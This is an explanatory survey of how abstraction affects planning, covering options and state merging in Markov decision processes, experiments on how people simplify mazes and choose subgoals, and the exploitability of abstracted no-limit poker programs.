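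Problems of this form are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Sutton and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its full value.

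The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from there on. Under an optimal policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum is over all next states. A robot that knows these values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest total in the brackets.

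Value iteration is a standard way to compute the values. The planner starts with a guess for every cell, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get better ones, and repeats. If the goal starts with its correct value and every other cell starts at zero, information about the goal's value spreads outward one cell per pass.

### Hallway options

Sutton and colleagues define an option by the set of states I where it can start, the policy π it follows, and a function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. They built eight hallway options, two for each room. Each one can start anywhere in its room, follows the shortest path toward one of the room's two hallways, and stops when the robot leaves the room.

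To plan with an option, the robot has to predict where it leads. The prediction consists of the discounted reward that the robot expects to collect on the way and, for each state s′ in which the option o might stop, the number

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × P(o stops in s′ after k steps),

summed over all durations k. Since this number already includes the discount for the time spent, the planner can use options in the Bellman equation just as it uses actions, without multiplying by γ again.

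With the goal in one of the hallways, two passes of value iteration over single moves left most cells at zero. With the hallway options, the first pass gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second pass did the same for the rest of the grid. The planner then had an optimal policy for every cell. Each pass was also cheaper, because the planner compared two options per cell instead of four moves, and each option had two likely outcomes instead of four. (This leaves out the work of building the options and their predictions, which Sutton and colleagues supplied in advance.)

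The goal's position made this case easy. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never fully solve the problem. At best, a robot using them could run back and forth between hallways and might cross the goal by chance. A planner with both options and single moves did much better. It worked outward from the goal cell by cell for two passes, reached a hallway, and then continued room by room. By the fourth pass it had nearly correct values everywhere, while single moves alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

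The same thing happened when the robot had to learn by trial and error. Options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even on its first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the robot that had only hallway options ended up doing worse than the others.

### Cutting the corners

An agent can recover some of the lost value by switching options before the current one finishes. In another experiment by Sutton and colleagues, a robot crossed an open plane in tiny steps, using seven options that each led straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, compared with 425 for the optimal path. When the robot could check at every step whether another option had become more valuable, and switch if so, it cut the corners and arrived in 474 steps. This removed almost three-quarters of the extra steps for very little extra computation.

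They also proved that interrupting options in this way never lowers the expected value from any state. The benefit can be large when finishing an option wastes time. In one task, the robot had to push a mass to a target, and the only option available at the start brought the mass to a stop halfway. The robot took over 200 steps to reach the target when it finished that option first, and 121 when it switched early.

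Another advantage of plans made of options is that, if the predictions for each option are correct, the robot will on average get exactly the value the planner calculated, even when a better policy exists. Sutton and colleagues point out that plans over merged states generally lack this guarantee, because a merged state is an average of places that may behave differently.

### Merging states

In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) worked out how much value an agent can lose by planning over merged states. They distinguished exact merging, which combines states only if they are identical in some chosen respect, from approximate merging, which allows small differences.

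Exact merging works very well on a grid the researchers call Upworld, where the robot earns a reward only for reaching the top row. All cells in a row are equally far from the top, so the planner can merge each row into a single state without losing any value. That reduces a grid ten cells high and four wide from 40 states to 10, and the result would still be 10 if the grid were a million cells wide. But when they randomly generated an MDP with 100 states, no two states had the same values, so exact merging did not reduce the number of states.

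For approximate merging, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose the planner merges two states only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. It then finds the best policy for the smaller problem and follows it in the original one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues proved that the value loss from any state is at most

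2ε/(1 − γ)².

To see where this comes from, suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Merging can change an action's value by up to 0.01, and because each value depends on the values of later states, these changes can add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The planner might then overrate one action by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, and so choose an action that is 0.2 worse than the best. If it does this at every step, the discounted loss adds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

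The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01 at three discount factors, and the highest possible value in any MDP with such rewards, 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Largest loss under the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200 points. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though a difference of 0.01 is only a ten-thousandth of that value. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so an agent that cares about the distant future has to merge states very cautiously to be certain of doing well.

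But the bound describes the worst case. The agent would lose that much value only if the errors were as large as possible, favored the wrong action and recurred at every step. In practice, errors often don't affect which action the agent chooses. For example, if the best action in a state is worth 5 and the next best 4, an error of 0.1 doesn't change the choice.

Experiments by Abel and colleagues show how large the gap between the bound and the actual loss can be. In one test problem, Taxi, a driver on a grid must pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. At a discount factor of 0.95, merging with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the bound on the loss for this range is between 16 and 20 out of a possible 20. With slightly more merging, performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this drop to the all-or-nothing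 goal. Once the planner can't distinguish two situations that matter (for example, whether the passenger is in the taxi), it may never finish a trip and so earn nothing. In the random MDP, which had many nearly optimal policies, value declined gradually as they merged more states.

### Merged states with options inside them

A planner can treat a whole room as one state while the robot still uses its exact position in the room to choose actions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) pairs each merged state with options that start anywhere inside it and end as soon as the robot leaves. The high-level plan only specifies which option to use in each room, and the option's own policy can choose a different action in each cell.

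Abel gives four conditions, each of which is enough for such a combination to preserve a nearly optimal policy. The simplest is that every merged state has at least one option whose value is within ε of following the optimal policy until the robot leaves that state, whichever of its cells the robot starts from. The value loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 1 out of 100 when γ is 0.99.

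Two other conditions compare what the options do rather than their values. For the first, it is enough that some option in each merged state collects similar rewards to the optimal behavior and leaves the robot in similar places after a similar time. The second applies to problems where all the reward comes from reaching a goal, and the option only has to match the optimal behavior's probabilities of where and when it ends. The remaining condition requires the rewards and movements in the simplified model to stay close to those in the original at each step.

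These bounds limit the loss of the best policy the agent could express with its options, while the 2016 bound applies to the policy a planner actually gets by optimizing the simplified model. So although these bounds look much better than the ones for merged states alone, they aren't directly comparable. A robot with one excellent option and nine terrible ones in each room satisfies Abel's simplest condition, but it still has to find out which option is excellent.

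*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to hierarchies, in which rooms merge into floors, floors merge into buildings, and the options at each level use those below. It proves that a hierarchy can also preserve nearly optimal policies, under certain assumptions about how each level is built. Losses can still add up across levels. If the best policy at each level is at most 0.1 worse than the best policy at the level below, a three-level hierarchy loses at most 0.3.

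### Fewer decisions

The bounds get worse as the discount factor γ approaches 1 because the agent has more chances to make mistakes that matter. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. If each of its decisions lasts ten steps, the discount factor from one decision to the next is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the effective horizon is about 10.5 decisions.

Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, a paper first presented in 1998, show how this affects value loss. They divide a grid into regions and let the planner choose only among options that last until the robot leaves its region. To build an option, their method assigns an estimated value to each exit and then finds the best policy inside the region, given those estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the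 loss is at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). If every option also lasts at least τ steps, the bound falls to

2εγ^τ/(1 − γ^τ).

When ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, using options that last at least ten steps reduces the largest possible loss from 1.98 to about 0.19.

Longer options speed up planning for the same reason. Each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 the planner may need about 460 passes to reduce its initial error to 1%. With ten-step options, 46 passes are enough. Hauskrecht and colleagues' planner also considers fewer states, because it makes decisions only at the borders between regions. In a maze of 121 cells and 11 rooms, this reduced the time per pass from 0.045 to 0.019 seconds.

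The drawback is that the robot has to commit for longer. Suppose it sets out for the left door, slips a few times and ends up next to the right door, which would have been just as good. The option will still take it all the way back across the room to the left door. Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that the planner needs another option for this case, which leads to the nearest door. Alternatively, the robot could interrupt the option, as in the landmark experiment.

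### When every part is perfect but the whole is not

Some losses remain even if the agent solves every subtask perfectly. Thomas Dietterich explains why in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which distinguishes two standards weaker than full optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the given hierarchy earns more reward. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies for the smaller subtasks inside it.

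Dietterich's example has two rooms connected by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room, has to reach a goal in the right room and loses one point per move. The hierarchy has two subtasks, leaving the left room and then going to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the upper door and two from the lower door. The quickest way to leave the room is by the lower door, which makes the whole trip eight moves. Going through the upper door would take five. The robot completes each subtask in as few moves as possible but still wastes three moves overall, because the first subtask counts only the moves needed to leave the room.

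The remedy is to count the rest of the journey when choosing a door. If the robot loses two extra points for leaving by the upper door and six for leaving by the lower one, it will choose the upper door, and the recursively optimal policy becomes fully optimal. But then the subtask only suits this goal. A robot that learns to leave the room by the nearest door can use that skill on any errand, which is why Dietterich settled for recursive optimality. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), his method also allows a compromise, in which the programmer adds selected facts to a subtask, such as the final destination, to restore hierarchical optimality where it is most important.

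A careless subtask definition can waste far more than three moves. Suppose the robot can also move left, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Except in a few cells near the goal, the quickest way to complete this subtask is to go back through a door. The robot then has to leave the left room again, so it goes back and forth forever, completing each subtask in the fewest possible moves. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

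### Options that slow learning down

An agent that gains options but keeps all its single moves can still carry out every policy it could before, including the optimal one. But it has more choices to compare in every state. Hauskrecht and colleagues found that adding options to the single moves in their 121-cell maze raised the time per pass from 0.045 to 0.12 seconds.

This can be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the number of passes the planner needs, but sometimes it doesn't. Hauskrecht had proved that if every initial value estimate is too high, a planner with extra options needs at least as many passes as one without them. The planner has to bring these estimates down, but it gives each state the value of its best-looking choice. An option that ends in a state whose value is still too high can therefore keep the estimate too high for longer. In the maze, adding options slowed convergence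 after an optimistic start and sped it up after a pessimistic one.

Options can also send a learner to the wrong places. Abel tested "covering options", which connect states that are far apart so that an agent wandering at random will see the whole environment sooner. In a four-room grid, they reduced the expected time for a random walk to visit every cell from about 1,095 steps to 672. But agents given these options from the start didn't learn significantly faster than agents with only single moves. The options helped a lot in a simulated car race but made learning worse in the Tower of Hanoi.

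When agents instead built covering options during learning, they reliably found a good policy for the same Hanoi puzzle. Overall, the options helped more often than they hurt, though each of the main comparisons averaged only five runs. The method chose options only for distance, so nothing made them match the subgoals that make Hanoi easy, such as gathering the smaller disks on one peg.

### Does finding the abstraction mean solving the problem first?

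Most of these guarantees face an objection. The planner can safely merge states with similar optimal values, but to know those values it would have to solve the problem, and then it wouldn't need the abstraction. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues solved each MDP before merging its states because they wanted to find out how much merging is possible. Their results therefore don't show that an agent could have found the same abstractions with little compute. Abel's simplest condition on options raises the same problem, because it compares each option with the optimal policy.

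One answer is that the method of Hauskrecht and colleagues needs only approximate values for the exits of each region. If all the planner has to go on is that these values lie between 0 and 10, it can build an option for every combination of estimates at intervals of 0.1. For a room with two exits, that makes about 10,000 options, and building them would probably take longer than solving the original problem. But the planner often has more information. If there is no reward inside the room, for example, only the relative values of the exits matter, so far fewer options are enough.

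The planner can also merge states that have similar rewards and lead to similar places. It can check this without knowing any optimal values, but the guarantee is much weaker. For a problem with 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the corresponding bound on lost value from Abel and colleagues is about 1,800, even though the largest possible loss is 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

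In practice, it works better to use the same abstraction many times. If a delivery robot works in one building for years, it makes sense to spend a long time studying the corridors. Hauskrecht and colleagues tested this on three mazes by moving the goal to 25 random places. After each move, the planner planned in full detail in the room with the new goal and reused its existing options everywhere else.

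| Maze | Time to prepare options | Time per goal, without and with options | Increase in average travel cost | Goals needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cells | 5.5 s | 1.22 s and 0.96 s | 1% | 22 |
| 66 cells | 12.6 s | 2.61 s and 2.04 s | 14% | 23 |
| 121 cells | 24.5 s | 5.94 s and 4.89 s | 8% | 24 |

The savings per goal are only about a fifth, but the number of goals needed to break even hardly increases as the mazes get larger. However, people had already divided these mazes into rooms, and rooms are an unusually good guide to which cells belong together.

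Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, did without that help. Their program groups cells into pairs and looks for an option that leads from each pair to a neighboring one. It keeps a pair together only if the option costs about the same, and succeeds about as often, from both cells. These checks involve only nearby cells, so the program doesn't need to be given the goal, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the grid. It took about 100 seconds on a grid of 10,000 cells, or a tenth of a second per problem when spread over the 1,000 combinations of start and goal they tested.

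If the goal is inside a group of cells, the planner switches to a detailed local plan once the robot is close. This avoids the problem that the hallway options had with a goal in the middle of a room. On open grids, the planner was typically about 30 times faster than a leading exact planner, and its routes had about 1.25 times the optimal cost. On a simulated river with a current, it was about 800 times faster, at 1.4 times the optimal cost.

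Much of this speed came from treating every option as certain to succeed, rather than from merging cells. When Isaza and colleagues ignored chance but kept all 10,000 cells of a grid separate, the planner needed less than 1% of the exact planner's time and found routes only slightly worse than optimal. Merging cells made planning faster still but the routes worse. The routes also got worse as the robot's moves became less reliable, because the randomness the planner ignored then mattered more.

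An agent that faces a problem only once can't justify the work of building an abstraction by reusing it on later problems, but it may be able to reuse one from a similar problem it has already solved. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* explores that possibility. The more recent *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) starts with a given set of skills and learns which features of the world the agent must track to plan with them without losing value. The agent can then ignore anything that doesn't affect the outcomes or rewards of its skills, but it needs a good set of skills to begin with.

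## Human planners: choosing what to leave out of a maze

Someone crossing a living room to open a window notices the coffee table in the way and ignores the bookcase. This choice feels effortless, even though finding a good abstraction can take as much work as solving the problem. Psychologists have used mazes and small networks to test which details people keep and how close their choices come to an ideal trade-off.

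### Counting the cost of thinking

Most of these experiments use a standard called resource rationality, set out by Lieder and Griffiths (2020) in *Resource-rational analysis*. It weighs the value of the behavior that a way of thinking produces against the time and effort the thinking takes. Suppose a driver can take a familiar route in 30 minutes or spend ten minutes with a map to find one that takes 25. For a single trip, the familiar route is the resource-rational choice, because studying the map would take ten minutes and save only five. If the driver makes the trip every day, the time saved makes up for the time spent on the map after two days. By the same reasoning, satisficing is rational once the likely benefit of further search no longer justifies the time and effort.

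Resource rationality draws on Simon's work and on bounded optimality, a concept from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, but it may still perform badly. The best chess program that fits on a pocket calculator would lose to any strong player. Resource rationality therefore differs from near-maximizing, which depends only on the result. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues point out in *A space of goals* (2022) that an agent that counts information processing against a route may prefer a longer one because it is simpler and safer.

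### Which obstacles people keep in mind

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues applied this standard to mazes. (Two of them, Abel and Littman, also worked on the bounds for merged states.) Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles. Participants used the arrow keys to move a circle to a goal.

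In the model, a planner picks some of the obstacles to represent, ignores the rest and finds the best route through the simplified maze. The model then tries out that plan in the real maze. The value of representing a set of obstacles c is

V(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|,

where |c| is the number of obstacles in the set and U is, apart from a slight discount, minus the number of moves the plan takes. Suppose that a planner who keeps all seven obstacles finds a 12-move route, for a value of −19. If keeping only two of them gives the same route, the value rises to −14. Dropping one of those two might lead to a 15-move route, for a value of −16. The planner should therefore keep both. A plan that runs into an ignored obstacle can do much worse, because the circle may get stuck there.

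Ho and colleagues worked out a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible subsets of seven obstacles. They assumed that people usually choose the best subset and occasionally one that is nearly as good. From this they calculated the probability that a person would represent each obstacle, and they compared these probabilities with data from 825 people.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
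| Initial | 161 | Obstacles stay in view | Awareness |
| Planning in advance | 162 | Obstacles vanish after the first move | Awareness |
| Critical mazes | 156 | As above, with some important obstacles far from the best route | Awareness for half, recall for half |
| Hovering, initial mazes | 167 | Obstacles appear only under the mouse pointer | Which ones people reveal, and for how long |
| Hovering, critical mazes | 179 | As above | As above |

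To measure awareness, Ho and colleagues highlighted each obstacle after the maze and asked participants how aware of it they had been. In the first experiment, reported awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability. To test recall, the researchers showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted participants' accuracy and confidence. It also predicted which obstacles people chose to reveal with the mouse.

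People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or passed near it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same patterns for the same length of time but asked them only to watch for a red dot. Another group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for both groups' responses.

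They also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as how often a standard search program would run into each obstacle and the obstacle's distance from the route. In the first two experiments, distance from the route was the most important predictor of awareness, and the model came second. In the critical mazes, which were designed to distinguish between the explanations, the model came first. Removing it worsened the fit to recall accuracy by 112 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra predictors. Removing any other predictor worsened the fit by at most 6 points.

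This is good evidence that people notice and remember the obstacles that affect their plans. It is weaker evidence that they strike the best possible balance, because a model can correctly predict which obstacles people notice more but not how many they keep in mind.

### Choosing subgoals on a network

People also simplify planning by using subgoals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who has to get from work to the post office. If they already know the way to a café on the route, it may be easier to plan the trip to the café first and then the rest.

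Their model lowers a route's score for each step it takes and for the time spent searching for it. A good set of subgoals gives high scores on average over all the trips a person might have to make. Which subgoals are good depends on how the person searches. Splitting a trip at its midpoint helps a planner that explores systematically, but it hurts one that wanders at random, because that planner might have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

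Earlier experiments mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoals. Correa and colleagues compared the theories on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. They randomly chose 30 networks from the 1,676 that suited an experiment, and taught each participant one of them. Each place was shown as an icon at a random position on a circle, so distance on the screen gave no clue to the route. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place, but they saw the full map between some trips.

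After 30 practice trips and some shorter ones, participants answered three kinds of question. For ten trips, they named a place they would visit on the way. For the same ten, they said which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to. The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did. The scores are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

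| Basis for choosing subgoals | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Search cost, repeated deeper searches | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Shortest description of good routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Clusters of well-connected places | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Places visited most often in practice | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
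| Search cost, random wandering | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

The best computation-saving model assumes that the planner searches one step ahead, then starts again and searches two steps ahead, and so on. This takes little memory but a lot of repetition. The model did better than both rival theories of what subgoals are for (the fourth and fifth rows). A simpler rule, betweenness centrality, did better still. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, and its choices are usually close to those of the best computation-saving model. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as an approximation.

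The answers are self-reports, and their link to behavior is modest. When several shortest routes were available, the route participants took passed through the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. Participants who named subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes, though the instructions had suggested that subgoals might help.

The routes were not especially close to optimal either. Participants took 36% more steps than necessary in the first half of practice and 20% more in the second. Correa and colleagues analyzed 806 of the 952 people who finished, excluding those who still took at least 75% more steps than necessary late in practice.

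### Where attention departs from the ideal

Human attention is less precise than in the model of Ho and colleagues, where the planner keeps or drops each obstacle separately. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the first two maze experiments and reports a new one with 35 people, which used an eye tracker to check that they kept looking at the center of the screen while planning. Participants who were aware of one obstacle tended to also be aware of its two nearest neighbors, even after accounting for how useful each obstacle was.

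The researchers added this spillover to the model by averaging each obstacle's probability with the mean probability of any neighbors within three squares. For example, if an important obstacle has a probability of 0.9 and its only neighbor has 0.1, both end up at 0.5, so the important obstacle gets too little attention and the irrelevant one gets too much. This "spotlight" version fitted the awareness reports better than the original model in all three experiments.

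People came closer to the ideal when the important obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. They also solved these mazes faster and by shorter routes. In the new experiment, the spotlight improved the predictions only for mazes with important obstacles on both sides. Some participants favored one side in nearly every maze, whether or not it helped. In three mazes, participants on average favored the wrong side.

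Surprisingly, participants were faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the original model's predictions. The researchers suspect that other influences, such as having the important obstacles on one side, affected both speed and awareness. The mazes were also so easy that participants solved 95% of them within 20 seconds and within nine moves of the shortest route, so a better abstraction had little room to improve the result.

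The spillover may not be a mistake. The original model assumes that every obstacle takes the same effort to represent, but ignoring something next to an important obstacle may also take effort, so it could be easier to notice both. However, almost any behavior looks rational if researchers can add a new kind of effort to the model whenever a prediction fails. They can guard against this by estimating the effort from some tasks and testing those estimates on others. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the width of each person's spotlight from the one-sided mazes and used it to predict awareness in the others. This improved the predictions further, though the data for each person were limited.

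### The cost of choosing what to ignore

Even if people chose the ideal simplification, it would be hard to explain how. To find it, Ho and colleagues solved 128 planning problems per maze, one for each subset of the seven obstacles. One of these was the full maze, whose solution alone would have given the best route. With 30 obstacles, there would be more than a billion subsets. Choosing which states to merge is circular in the same way, and Correa and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best set of subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Ho and colleagues say their procedure is not meant to describe how people think.

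Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a planner that never has to compare simplifications. Its representation initially contains only the goal and the central cross, and it imagines following the shortest route. Before each imagined step, it checks whether anything in the visible maze blocks the way. If so, it adds that obstacle to its representation and plans a new route from there. It also gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't needed for a while. Obstacles that don't block any of its imagined steps are never added.

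This model predicted which obstacles people revealed with the mouse better than the ideal model did. Its correlations in the two hovering experiments were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the ideal model. The two models predicted recall almost equally well. On 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time planner also kept fewer obstacles in memory on average than the ideal model, without performing worse. However, it considers only what matters to the route it is simulating, so it may miss a better route elsewhere.

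Chen and colleagues separated the two models more sharply with a different task, in which participants predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. The ball was certain or nearly certain to touch some bumpers that didn't affect where it landed. It would hit others only about half the time, but they could change the result. The ideal model leaves out the first kind and keeps the second. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted. Its predictions correlated with recall at 0.84, while the ideal model's correlated at −0.65. People seem to remember what they encounter while imagining the path, whether or not it affects the outcome.

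### Outside the maze

The just-in-time method works in these tasks because nothing else moves, objects affect only what is close to them, and the whole scene stays in view, so a glance at the next step is enough to reveal a problem. Someone planning to open a restaurant can't see everything that matters. The landlord may be about to sell the building, and imagining the opening night won't reveal that. The maze experiments also gave people the goal and limited the possible obstacles to seven. They show that people can simplify sensibly under those conditions, but they didn't test how close to optimal people come when they first have to think of what might go wrong.

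Experience can make up for some of this. Chen and colleagues suggest that people crossing their hometown use landmarks they already know. Like the delivery robot with its ready-made options, they don't have to build a new representation for each trip. A person could also learn useful subgoals by remembering which places come up on many different trips, which would approximate betweenness centrality. But in Correa and colleagues' experiment, the places people had visited most often predicted their choice of subgoals fairly poorly, so it is still unclear how people find subgoals.

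Learned simplifications can also mislead. A commuter who always thinks in terms of roads may save effort but never notice that a footpath would be quicker. Psychologists use the term "functional fixedness" for cases such as failing to see that a box of thumbtacks could serve as a shelf. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* explains this kind of rigidity by adding a second penalty, for switching between representations. In two online studies with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both penalties accounted for participants' good and bad choices as well as their reaction times.

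## Poker: strong play and large losses from the same abstraction

In poker, whatever a player loses through a bad simplification goes to the opponent, who therefore has a reason to look for it, whereas nobody gains when a commuter loses a few minutes by overlooking a footpath. Poker also lets researchers measure how much a player can lose by relying on an abstraction. They can compute this loss exactly in small versions of the game and find a lower bound on it in the full game.

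### The game and its equilibrium

Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a game for two players. At the start of each hand, one player puts in a compulsory bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. The players bet after receiving two private cards each, again after three shared cards are dealt, again after a fourth and again after a fifth. A player can fold and give up the pot, call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand wins the pot. "No-limit" means that players can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, which in most research is 200 big blinds.

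No-limit poker is enormous because players can choose their bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ when the rules fix the bet sizes. Researchers essentially solved the fixed-bet game in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Faster computers had made that feasible, but the no-limit game has about 10¹⁴⁶ times as many decision points.

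Solving such a game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy in poker is partly random. The player sometimes bluffs with a weak hand and sometimes just calls with a strong one, so the opponent can't work out the cards from the bets. If the players swap positions after every hand, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent. Such a strategy therefore has an exploitability of zero.

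Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the poker figures below use this unit unless stated otherwise. Professionals consider 50 a good margin. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, because folding loses 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind.

### Playing from a smaller game

Until 2017, the strongest no-limit programs all worked in roughly the same way.

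1. They grouped similar hands. After the fourth shared card, there are about 55 million different combinations of private and shared cards, even if we ignore differences that only swap one suit for another. A program might sort these into a few thousand groups, according to how likely each hand is to win and how much it might improve, and then play every hand in a group identically.
2. They allowed only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all remaining chips.
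3. They solved the resulting small game, usually by a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself many times. After each round it works out how much better every other action would have done at each decision, and it takes the more successful actions more often from then on. Its average strategy gradually approaches an equilibrium of the small game.
4. They translated real play back into the small game. The program looked up the group its hand belonged to and treated the opponent's bet as the nearest size it knew.

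Suppose the pot contains 100 chips and the opponent bets 80. A program that models only bets of 50 and 100 treats the bet as 100. If it calls, it plays on as if the pot held 300 chips instead of 260.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that this method reduces some 10¹⁶⁰ situations to around 10¹⁴, so each set of instructions covers an average of about 10¹⁴⁶ real situations.

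### What a simple counter-strategy found

Programs of this kind competed every year in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2016, the top three beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The margins were so small that all three might have been playing almost perfectly.

Nobody can compute the best reply to a strategy in the full no-limit game, so Lisý and Bowling wrote a program, local best response, that looks for a fairly good one. It can look up how likely the tested program is to take each action with any hand. It starts by giving equal probability to every private hand the tested program could hold, and updates these probabilities after each action. For example, if the tested program would raise 80% of the time with two aces and 10% of the time with two sevens, a raise makes aces eight times as likely relative to sevens as they were before. Local best response then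 chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that either the tested program folds immediately or neither player bets again.

This assumption is crude, but the method makes only legal moves, so it can't win more on average than the best possible reply. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested two earlier entries from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean, and the programs that came second and third in 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They couldn't test the winner in time. They also built a program that didn't group cards and whose only bet sizes were the pot and all-in. The table shows how much each program lost per hand. A negative number means the program won.

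| Actions open to the counter-strategy | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Only bets in the program's own small game, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | unknown | unknown | −536 |
| 56 actions, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

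Even after allowing for luck in the cards, each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180. They would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Their true exploitability is probably higher, because the counter-strategy is greedy. For example, when it could use all 56 actions from the first round, it won only 763 from Slumbot, because it bet too much before it had enough information about Slumbot's cards.

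The third row of the table separates errors caused by the card groups from errors caused by the bet sizes. If the counter-strategy makes only bets that the program's small game contains, the program never has to translate a bet. Its losses must then come from the card groups, apart from any error in solving the small game, which Lisý and Bowling thought was minor in recent programs. The two versions of Hyperborean lost over 4,700 against this restricted counter-strategy. Adding unfamiliar bet sizes raised the loss by about 300 for the 2013 version and not at all for the 2014 version.

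The program without card groups had the opposite weakness. To keep full detail about the cards, it had to simplify the betting drastically, even though it used almost 2 terabytes of memory and 14 years of processor time on a version of the game with stacks half the usual size. An exact best reply limited to the program's own bet sizes could win just 90 per hand. With other bet sizes, the counter-strategy won 2,403, and it still won 1,849 with only seven actions. When the program translated unfamiliar bets more carefully, by choosing at random between the nearest of its own sizes, it still lost about 1,980.

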